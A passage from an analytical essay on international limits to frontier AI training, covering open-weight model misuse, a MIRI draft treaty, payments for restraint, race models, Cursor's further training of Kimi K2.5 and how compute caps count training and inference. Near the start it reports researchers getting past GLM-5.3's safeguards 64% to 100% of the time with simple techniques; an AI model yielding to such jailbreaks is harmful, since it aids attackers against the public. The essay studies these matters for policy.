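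The evidence on hacking does not clearly favor publication. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, said in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His point is about how well each side uses a model, not how fast it gets one, so publication could favor attackers even if Commey's condition on substitutes holds. The safeguards may also prevent less misuse than Commey assumes. In the illustrative figures, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but Fasano and colleagues, testing a competitor's product, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

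People who favor openness reply that open models spread defensive capabilities too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

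### From publishing a model to training one

Commey's analysis starts with a model that already exists, which limits what it implies for a ban on training. Theft, distillation, resold access and foreign releases all require that somebody has trained the model. If nobody has, an adversary can get it only by building it. Under a halt that every state obeyed, neither adversaries nor defenders would have the model, and adversaries would gain no advantage from getting substitutes faster.

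A halt still might not delay states that cheat or never join. A state that trained in secret would get the capability while every state that kept its promise waited, which is an extreme case of Commey's condition. Restraint by one country has the same problem. Axios reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones were tuning their open-weight models to be better at hacking. A halt therefore needs broad membership and working inspections far more than a decision to keep one model closed does.

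Commey's analysis of early access for defenders applies more directly. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became public. Such a head start succeeds only if defenders deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the model goes public. In Commey's illustrative figures, defenders need about five months on average to deploy, and a six-month head start works about 60% of the time. If adversaries find substitutes every three months on average and defenders need two years, even a one-year head start works only 11% of the time.

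A halt that covered every developer would leave adversaries fewer substitutes to find, and defenders' head start would last as long as the halt did. Defenders could keep using the best closed models to repair software while public models stopped improving. But they would go without the better defensive tools that further training might have produced, which is a real loss if Delangue is right that one good defense can spread widely.

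### If public models are already dangerous enough

The most serious objection to a halt is that it may come too late. If a model that anyone can download can already help a small group cause a catastrophe, states would give up training the next one and still face that danger.

Nobody can rule this out by testing. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic said the same month that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, AISI had found that a public model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, though that result doesn't measure the model's ability to help develop such weapons.

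The harm observed so far is much smaller than a catastrophe. The attacks the NCSC describes exploit old weaknesses and are easy to detect, and GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome. Even if today's models could cause a catastrophe, more capable ones could put it within reach of more people or make a worse one possible. But the objection is right about existing dangers, for which a limit on training has to come with better defenses or with limits on running models.

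Scher and colleagues concede that if a model were dangerous to use, inference would need controls too. They say their proposal would have been sufficient when they wrote it, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Their judgment that existing models are safe enough to run is now more than a year old, and the draft works as written only if that judgment also holds for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

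Controls on inference are feasible for closed models. A government could require their owners to screen requests, check who their customers are or withdraw a model. The inspectors in the MIRI draft would begin by establishing whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. To control inference, they would also need to know which model was running and what it was doing, and they might see users' questions. Companies and intelligence services would have strong reasons to resist that.

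Once a model's weights are public, states can control only the hardware it runs on. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. Together, these have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, less than half the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so they could run that model only if the weights were heavily compressed or moved in and out of slower memory. Limits on chips would therefore make the largest public models harder to run in secret, but smaller ones would still run on undeclared chips.

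This protection would weaken if small models kept improving. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer chips have matched the frontier within a year. The MIRI draft permits small training runs, so developers could continue some of that work. Inspectors could not monitor every gaming computer. For dangers from models that can run on one, states would have to rely on defenses, such as getting security fixes to users before attackers can study them.

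## If the gap is small, is restraint worth paying for?

A state that agrees not to train frontier models may want something in return, such as AI chips or access to foreign models. It is hard to say what its promise is worth when public models are only a few months behind the frontier. If the state can download a model nearly as good as the best, it loses little by not training its own, so it should accept little in return. But whoever compensates it also seems to gain little, because the state will get nearly the same capability from a free public model a few months later.

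Both halves of this puzzle assume that somebody else goes on training better models and publishing them. If every state stops, nobody does.

### The loss depends on who else stops

A state's loss from forgoing its own training is the value of the difference between what it would have had and what it can download:

loss = V(the model it would have trained) − V(the best model it can get without training)

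V is the value of a model to that state. Under a draft like MIRI's, the state would also keep the models it had already finished, so the second term is the value of the better of its own best finished model and the best public one.

Suppose the frontier improves by r points a month on the ECI, public models trail it by m months, and a state is at the frontier when it stops. If it stops alone, it relies on its old model until public models overtake it after m months. From then on, it stays r × m points behind where it would have been. If all states stop, no better public model arrives, so the state is r × t points behind after t months and falls further behind for as long as the halt lasts.

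Epoch AI's averages for the spring of 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, would give r = 2. With those numbers as an illustration, the losses in index points are:

| Months after stopping | One state stops alone | All states stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 24 | 8 | 48 |

In the first four months the two cases cost the same. After two years, the joint halt costs six times as much.

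Real progress is less regular. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover, from August 2025 to April 2026. Epoch's two averages therefore don't imply a steady speed. At OpenAI's pace of about one point a month, a four-month lag would put a lone state 4 points behind, while a year-long joint halt would leave everyone 12 points below where they would otherwise have been, which is still three times the loss.

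The payer's gain follows the same pattern. Paying a single state to stop delays that state's capabilities by about four months. In a joint halt, no state develops capabilities above the current frontier for as long as the halt holds. The payer could reasonably give much more for that, and its own restraint would be part of what it gives.

A real cap would prevent less progress than the table assumes, because better methods would keep improving the models it permits. If those models still gained half a point a month, the joint loss after a year would be 18 points instead of 24, and the payer would get correspondingly less for its money.

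The formula also leaves out what rivals have. A state that stops alone ends up 8 points behind its competitors, while in a joint halt it keeps its position relative to them. A government that wants AI mainly for medicine and economic growth would lose more from a joint halt than from stopping alone, as the table suggests, but one that wants AI mainly so that no rival can dominate it might lose less.

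China is a special case because its companies publish the best public models. If China stopped alone, it would cut off the downloads that let a state stop without falling far behind. In Raschka's measurement of December 2026, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If American publishers kept up their pace, a Chinese halt would eventually set public models back by about that much for everyone, including China. Paying China to stop would therefore produce more delay than paying a state that only downloads, but still less than three months.

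### Faster progress makes the same lag more expensive

Because a lone state's loss is r × m, doubling the speed of progress doubles the loss even if the lag in months stays the same. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

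The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

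Anthropic is probably not the only company involved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed acceleration, and on those, models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Epoch notes that the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Hacking is similar, since an exploit either works or doesn't. A state that cares about cyber capabilities may therefore lose more from stopping than one that wants help with tasks nobody can score automatically.

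If the pace of progress doubled and the lag stayed at four months, a lone state in the example would lose 16 points instead of 8. Across the range Lorica reports, it would lose about 9 to 23 points. Those figures are probably somewhat high, because Epoch measured the 8-point gap in the spring of 2026, after part of the acceleration had happened.

The lag may also change. Suppose the leaders sped up from two points a month to four while their followers stayed at two. After a year, the gap would have grown from 8 points to 32, and the lag from four months to eight. The published lags haven't widened like this, but they cover only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying speed hasn't changed, but Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

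Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers' labor must be for overall AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and if labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to become about four to nine times as productive. Because each new idea is harder to find than the last, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

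In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, better models keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, and superintelligence arrives within a year. If that happened, a four-month lead might decide which state built it first. A state that stopped alone would then risk far more than the 16 points in the example, and it is hard to imagine a payment that would make up for that risk.

### Will the gap close by itself?

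Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep outspending everyone. They imagine one developer that always spends $1,000 on training and another whose spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. Hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year for both, and better algorithms make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. A standard formula links a model's error in predicting text to C, the effective training compute in FLOP:

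error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Every tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the error above the floor of 1.7. As both developers approach the floor, the rich one has less left to gain. With these numbers, its advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and is less than half as large by year ten. With an older estimate of the exponent, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a lone state would lose less every year by stopping, and others would have little reason to pay it to stop. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run have moved closer to the best ones on a common benchmark. But when they compared models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen.

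The formula describes how models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, now a major source of progress, or for training on AI-generated data. They also accept that a tiny difference in average error can mean a large difference in ability, especially in contests, where an opponent looks for the other side's weaknesses. On tasks with many steps, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

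METR's findings point to another problem with the formula, in which algorithms improve equally fast for everyone. If a company's own unreleased models produce many of its new methods, its rivals may not get those methods as quickly. METR's evidence is therefore the better guide to the next year or two for hacking and for AI research itself. The argument from diminishing returns is stronger for everyday uses such as translation, where a slightly weaker model is often good enough.

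### What formal models say about close races

A payer might also value a halt because states that are no longer racing have less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of that incentive in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams.

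Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and sets its safety level at s. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety level just below s − D, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is therefore D/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

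On this account, a small gap makes a halt more valuable because close rivals take the greatest risks. But paying one competitor to stop achieves little if the others keep racing. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster only from 87.5% to 83.3%.

The model assumes that there is a single finish line and that care always slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Public weights make such ignorance impossible. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reached a less pessimistic conclusion about openness with a later model. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they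 are close and cut safety drastically. They found public knowledge safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless a small lead brings a large advantage.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. Two states gain knowledge at random intervals, and in each period they can deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race and 0 if it wins, where e is always less than 1. If enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, that state waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it risks deploying early to get ahead, so the danger falls once it has caught up. Anyone deciding whether restraint is worthwhile therefore needs to know how hostile the two states are as well as how far apart they are.

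Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can increase overall risk, because states then deploy powerful versions they would otherwise have held back. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. This matters for anyone offering safety know-how in exchange for restraint.

None of these models lets one side give the other something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) added such an exchange in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that give up the bomb. In their model, the leader keeps doing research and the laggard stops. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the deal, both go back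 to racing.

Paying a laggard to stop racing doesn't work in this model. If the payments are regular, a laggard that stops falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses. If the payment is a lump sum, the laggard can take it and keep racing. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

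When the stakes are high, a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. Both sides accept the deal if the gap is two discoveries. If it is three or more, the leader refuses to share because the laggard is unlikely to catch up anyway. Nobody can say how many discoveries 8 ECI points represent, so the example cannot show whether the gap between the United States and China is now in the range where both would accept a deal.

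Public models undermine this bargain because the leader offers slightly outdated knowledge in return for restraint, and a state that can download near-frontier models already gets something very similar for free. Anyone seeking restraint would have to offer something the state cannot download, such as chips, access to the newest closed models or a halt of their own. The theoretical model does not cover that last option, because its leader never stops.

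### When a payment makes sense

Suppose a state's restraint is worth B to the payer, and the state would train frontier models with probability q if nobody paid it. The payer should offer at most q × B, and the state should accept any payment larger than what it loses by not training. A deal is possible only if q × B exceeds that loss. For example, if restraint were worth $10 billion, it would justify a payment of up to $9 billion to a state that was 90% likely to train without one, but only $1 billion if that likelihood were 10%.

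Paying one state to hold back AI development brings little benefit if other states continue and publish their results. The benefit is larger if they stop too, if the paid state is a major publisher, or if a delay of even a few months matters, as it can in hacking. The payer also has to be able to stop paying if the state cheats, so instalments tied to inspections are safer than a lump sum, particularly if the state could quickly build the restricted models after breaking the agreement.

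China comes closest to meeting these conditions. Moonshot and Z.ai are training new models now, so q is close to 1, and the public level depends heavily on what they release. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States and thinks states' incentives to sign may be sensitive to that gap. A payment to China would be worth most as part of a joint halt, because otherwise American companies would keep advancing the frontier and other publishers would follow them.

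For most other states, the problem is a low q, which the short lag lowers further. A government that can download a model a few months behind the best has little reason to spend billions on its own. The small gap therefore makes its restraint cheap to buy, but also makes it likely that the government would have held back anyway. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard far enough behind sometimes drops out without any payment. The states with the least to lose would be the first to accept an offer, so a payer that offered every state the same modest sum would mainly attract those that had no plans to train.

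A government could also announce a national frontier project in order to be paid for canceling it. The chips it has bought, the engineers it employs and the large models it has already trained are better evidence of its intentions than an announcement, because they are expensive to fake. They would not be proof, since a state might own a large cluster and use it only to run downloaded models.

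## Can further training of public models get round a cap?

A state that promises not to train frontier models can still download one and train it further. A cap usually counts only the computing that a developer adds, and someone else has already done the part of the training that takes the most computing. Under the MIRI draft, a state could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, took nearly six times as much and is free to download.

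The draft has a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. How tight that limit is depends on how much computing such training needs. The American company Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has disclosed enough about one of its models to allow an estimate.

### What Cursor did with a free model

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built it on Kimi K2.5 instead of pre-training a model from scratch, after comparing Kimi K2.5 with two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any one token.

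Cursor began with continued pre-training, mostly on code. This works like ordinary pre-training but starts from a finished model. Cursor then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks in copies of its own product.

The results of reinforcement learning depend partly on the continued pre-training that comes before it. Cursor gave a smaller open-weight model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after reinforcement learning. A limit on continued pre-training would therefore also reduce what a developer gains from reinforcement learning.

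Cursor reports these scores, in percent:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its tasks are long, with a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. But Composer 2 trained with the tools that the test uses, so some of the 25-point gain probably comes from familiarity with them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears if one uses Moonshot's own score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5.

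Even so, two months after Moonshot released the base, Cursor had a model that beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the work Cursor cares about. On 18 May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which uses the same base with more training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes it as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, for a fraction of the price.

### How much computing it took

The main text of the technical report doesn't give Composer 2's total training compute in FLOP. However, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of it came from the base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest from Cursor, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If the base model's compute is known, Cursor's share can be estimated at about three times that amount.

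A standard approximation puts training at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, about 2 to make a prediction and about 4 to work out how to correct the weights. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, gives about 15 trillion tokens of pre-training on top of an older model, Kimi K2, whose compute has to be added to the total. Build Fast with AI reads a chart from Cursor as attributing 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, another 7.5% to Kimi K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. On that reading, the two Moonshot stages used about the same amount of compute.

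| Training | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, added to Kimi K2 | 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The whole base | 2 × 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's share of Composer 2 | 3 × 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's share of Composer 2.5 | (85 ÷ 15) × 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The figure for the whole base matches Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's share is less certain. Robinson may have counted only the newer Moonshot stage as the base, which would halve the result for Composer 2. He may also have meant chip-hours, which don't convert directly into FLOP because Cursor used newer chips and less precise arithmetic. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pre-training alone, in which case the compute for Cursor's reinforcement learning would be additional.

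None of this changes the comparison with the MIRI draft. The draft treats all training of an existing model as post-training, so both of Cursor's phases would count toward the limit of 10²³ FLOP. Composer 2 used about 170 times that limit, and Composer 2.5 about 330 times. Even if the estimate for Composer 2 were ten times too high, Cursor would still have used about 17 times what the draft allows.

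An earlier case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came much closer to the limit. It was DeepSeek's first experiment in teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the related DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which would put the reinforcement learning at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Converting the chip-hours at the speed MIRI assumes for an H100 gives 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but chips rarely run that fast in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore used roughly 1.4 to 3.6 times the limit.

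Under the limit, a developer could train Kimi K2.5 on about 520 billion more tokens, or 3.5% of what Moonshot used in its last stage of pre-training. That is enough to matter, since DeepSeek trained its model to reason with a run not much larger. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 after post-training it, so the company had probably already made many of the gains that take the least compute.

### Does more reinforcement learning keep paying?

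Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this question. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how many similar, unseen problems the models solved as training went on. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the computing used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run correctly predicted progress over the next 50,000.

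In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, B was about 2. Then a developer who uses a third of M gets 10% of the possible gain, and one who uses three times M gets 90%. So a cap could remove most of the benefit or hardly any, depending on where it falls within this ninefold range of computing. They worked with models much smaller than Kimi K2.5, so their curve doesn't show where 10²³ FLOP would fall for a model of that size.

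They did find that a better starting model reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. A model with 17 billion active parameters matched an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore allow more capable models whenever someone published a stronger base model. A halt would stop companies from training new base models, but they could still publish the weights of closed models they had already finished.

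The ceiling also depends on the method. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the projected ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. No limit on FLOP would prevent a discovery like that, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research.

The curve also assumes a fixed set of training problems. Developers can add harder ones, so a ceiling on one set is not a permanent limit on the model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to solve most of its training tasks, so the company selected and created more difficult ones during the run. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests check the result.

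Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Some argue that it mostly makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, training should improve the average result but leave the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds about the same. Cursor found that both rose throughout the training of Composer 2. This evidence comes from one company and one kind of work, but it suggests that a public base model doesn't strictly limit what further training can add.

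### Gains that need no training

A cap on training does not directly limit inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing on each task improves a model about as much as multiplying its pre-training computing by five (0.7 of an order of magnitude). In Ord's example, if the owner of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP used 10,000 times as much computing on each task, the model might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

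Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reach similar figures. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. More inference than that usually brings no further improvement. In mathematics and programming, however, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. Both papers draw on the same 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

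A simple way to use more inference is to have the model produce many answers and keep the best. In programming and mathematics, a test can often identify the correct answer, so a model that is right once in a thousand attempts becomes useful. It is harder to pick the best of a thousand drafts of an essay on foreign policy. Much of hacking also has checkable results, so it is among the abilities that a training cap protects against least.

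These exchange rates may overstate how much current public models can still gain. Ord compares heavy inference with a model that answers immediately, whereas models such as Kimi K2.5 already work through long problems before answering. Their published scores therefore already reflect some of the thousandfold increase. Ord adds that many techniques plateau, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research.

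Inference is only one way to improve a system without a better base model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call all such improvements "non-model gains" and distinguish three kinds:

- Inference gains come from more computing per task. In one experiment, a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini after researchers had it combine and refine many of its own answers.
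- Systems gains come from scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
- Asset gains come from things the model's developer never had, such as classified data or specialized hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which a specialized dataset improved a model as much as 1,000 times more pre-training would have.

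A cap counts training compute, which doesn't match the three kinds of gain. Fine-tuning is training, so it would use part of the 10²³ FLOP even though Goemans and colleagues list it as a systems gain. A government that trained a public model on classified records would also use part of its allowance, but it could let the model search the same records without using any.

Cursor's test results suggest how much the software around a model, or scaffolding, can matter. With the same weights, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's setup and 73.0% in Moonshot's. This 7.9-point difference is nearly as large as the 8.6 points Composer 2 gained over its base in Cursor's setup after about 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The difference may not all come from scaffolding, since the two companies may have run the test differently in other respects.

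Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what can be achieved. Many of the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They accept that the model remains important but reply that cheaper gains let more people reach a dangerous level, even if the best achievable result stays the same. Both points apply to an agreement between states. A halt would keep the strongest systems below what new base models would have made possible, but more and more groups would be able to get the most out of existing models.

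### What the rules would have to count

Defenders of a cap can reply that training on Cursor's scale is hard to hide. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2,200 H100s three months. The 16 chips that anyone could keep undeclared would need about 35 years. The chip rule does much less to enforce the post-training limit, which 16 chips at full speed would reach in 73 days. Inspectors could therefore look for the chips that large projects need, but they could easily miss small projects.

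The computing used to train one model may be spread across several places. Cursor trained Composer 2 with chips in three regions, and a partner, Fireworks AI, generated the model's practice attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. An inspector who counted only the work at one site would have missed part of the run. To enforce a limit per model, inspectors have to add up the computing that different companies do in different countries.

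The cap also has to specify whether practice attempts count. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if a developer trains on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the total. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation makes up more than three quarters, and a rule that counted only changes to the weights would then leave out most of the computing. Aguirre's proposal, by contrast, includes the computing used to produce training data.

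This choice would matter more if developers could repeat the process many times. Ord describes a cycle in which a model uses heavy inference to produce better answers than it could give immediately, a new version learns to give those answers directly, and the new version then repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and after 40 days its final version could play at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, since progress might soon plateau or the engineering might take years. If it worked, a narrow definition of training would leave much of the improvement outside the cap.

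Similarly, if a limit applied to each training run separately, a series of permitted runs could add up to any amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by using cumulative training compute, with extra duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. By the estimates above, Kimi K2.5 falls below that line and Composer 2, at about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above it. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same method would bar any further training of Kimi K2.5, which already exceeds the cap. States could instead count only training done since the agreement began, or since the base model was published.

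Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that level because smaller amounts had little measurable effect on general performance in the models they studied. The rule would count Cursor's training, which used 300% of the base model's compute, but not DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which used 3.75%. For Kimi K2.5, 15% is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so MIRI's fixed limit is more than eight times stricter.

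Any cumulative count requires knowing which model a developer started from. Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi. A developer outside the company noticed an internal label in the product's responses, and Cursor founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that described Cursor's use as an authorized commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison 2026). Outsiders learned of the model's origin only by chance, even though neither company was breaking a rule. Inspectors with access to the code and weights would be more likely to find out.

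Inference would be harder to count toward a cap. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the model's training total. Ord points out that regulators would then have to look at how each owner uses a model, whereas a training threshold applies to the model itself. For a public model, they would have to look at how every copy is used.

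A shortage of chips does restrict heavy inference, however. A data center that can run 100,000 copies of a model can run only 100 if each uses a thousand times as much computing. Ord roughly estimates that, for a model like GPT-4, ten billion answers of a thousand tokens each, or ten million answers of a million tokens each, take as much computing as pre-training did. A state with few chips could therefore get excellent results on a handful of important problems, but could not offer the same quality to its whole economy.

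### What a cap stops, slows and misses

With a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the main sources of improvement would fare as follows:

| Source of improvement | Within the limit? | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the scale of Composer 2 | No, about 170 times over | Stops it, if inspectors can see the chips |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No, 1.4 to 3.6 times over | Slows it, because a shorter run is allowed |
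| Fine-tuning for a narrow task | Usually | Misses most of it |
| Generating practice attempts and training data | Depends on the definition of training | Slows it only if the rules count generation |
| More inference per task | Not counted | Misses it, though chips limit its scale |
| Scaffolding, tools and private data | Not counted | Misses it, unless the research ban applies |

The cap works best against the kind of further training that brought Cursor close to the leading closed models. Even if states enforced it, public models would keep improving through methods that need less compute, fastest in programming, mathematics and hacking.

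How far those means could go without a better base model is uncertain, but Cursor evidently expected to need one. In May 2026, after building two models on Kimi K2.5, the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, the total is almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 400 times the draft's cap on new models.

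## Should the limit fall on training runs or on chips?

A cap on training runs restricts one use of chips, while a limit on holdings restricts how many chips a state can have, whatever it uses them for. A speed limit and a limit on engine power differ in the same way.

The MIRI draft caps training runs and also has a rule about chips. The chip rule limits how much computing power anyone can keep out of inspectors' sight to 16 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't limit how many chips a state may own. Limiting a state's total stock would be a much bigger commitment.

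| | Training-run cap alone | Cap plus MIRI's cluster rule | Ceiling on total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state forgoes | Models that take more training than the cap allows | The same models, and undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Chips above the ceiling, and everything they could run |
| What it may still do | Own any number of chips and run any existing model | The same, but with inspectors watching its clusters | Anything its remaining chips can do, including training |
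| What others must check | What every large cluster is doing | Whether the state has declared every cluster, and what each is doing | How many chips the state has |
| How fast it could break out | As fast as its chips allow | Equally fast, but inspectors could see it start | More slowly, if the ceiling is low |

Once the chips have been found, a limit on chips is easier to check than a limit on training runs, because inspectors only have to count them. A limit on training runs also requires inspectors to tell forbidden training from permitted work.

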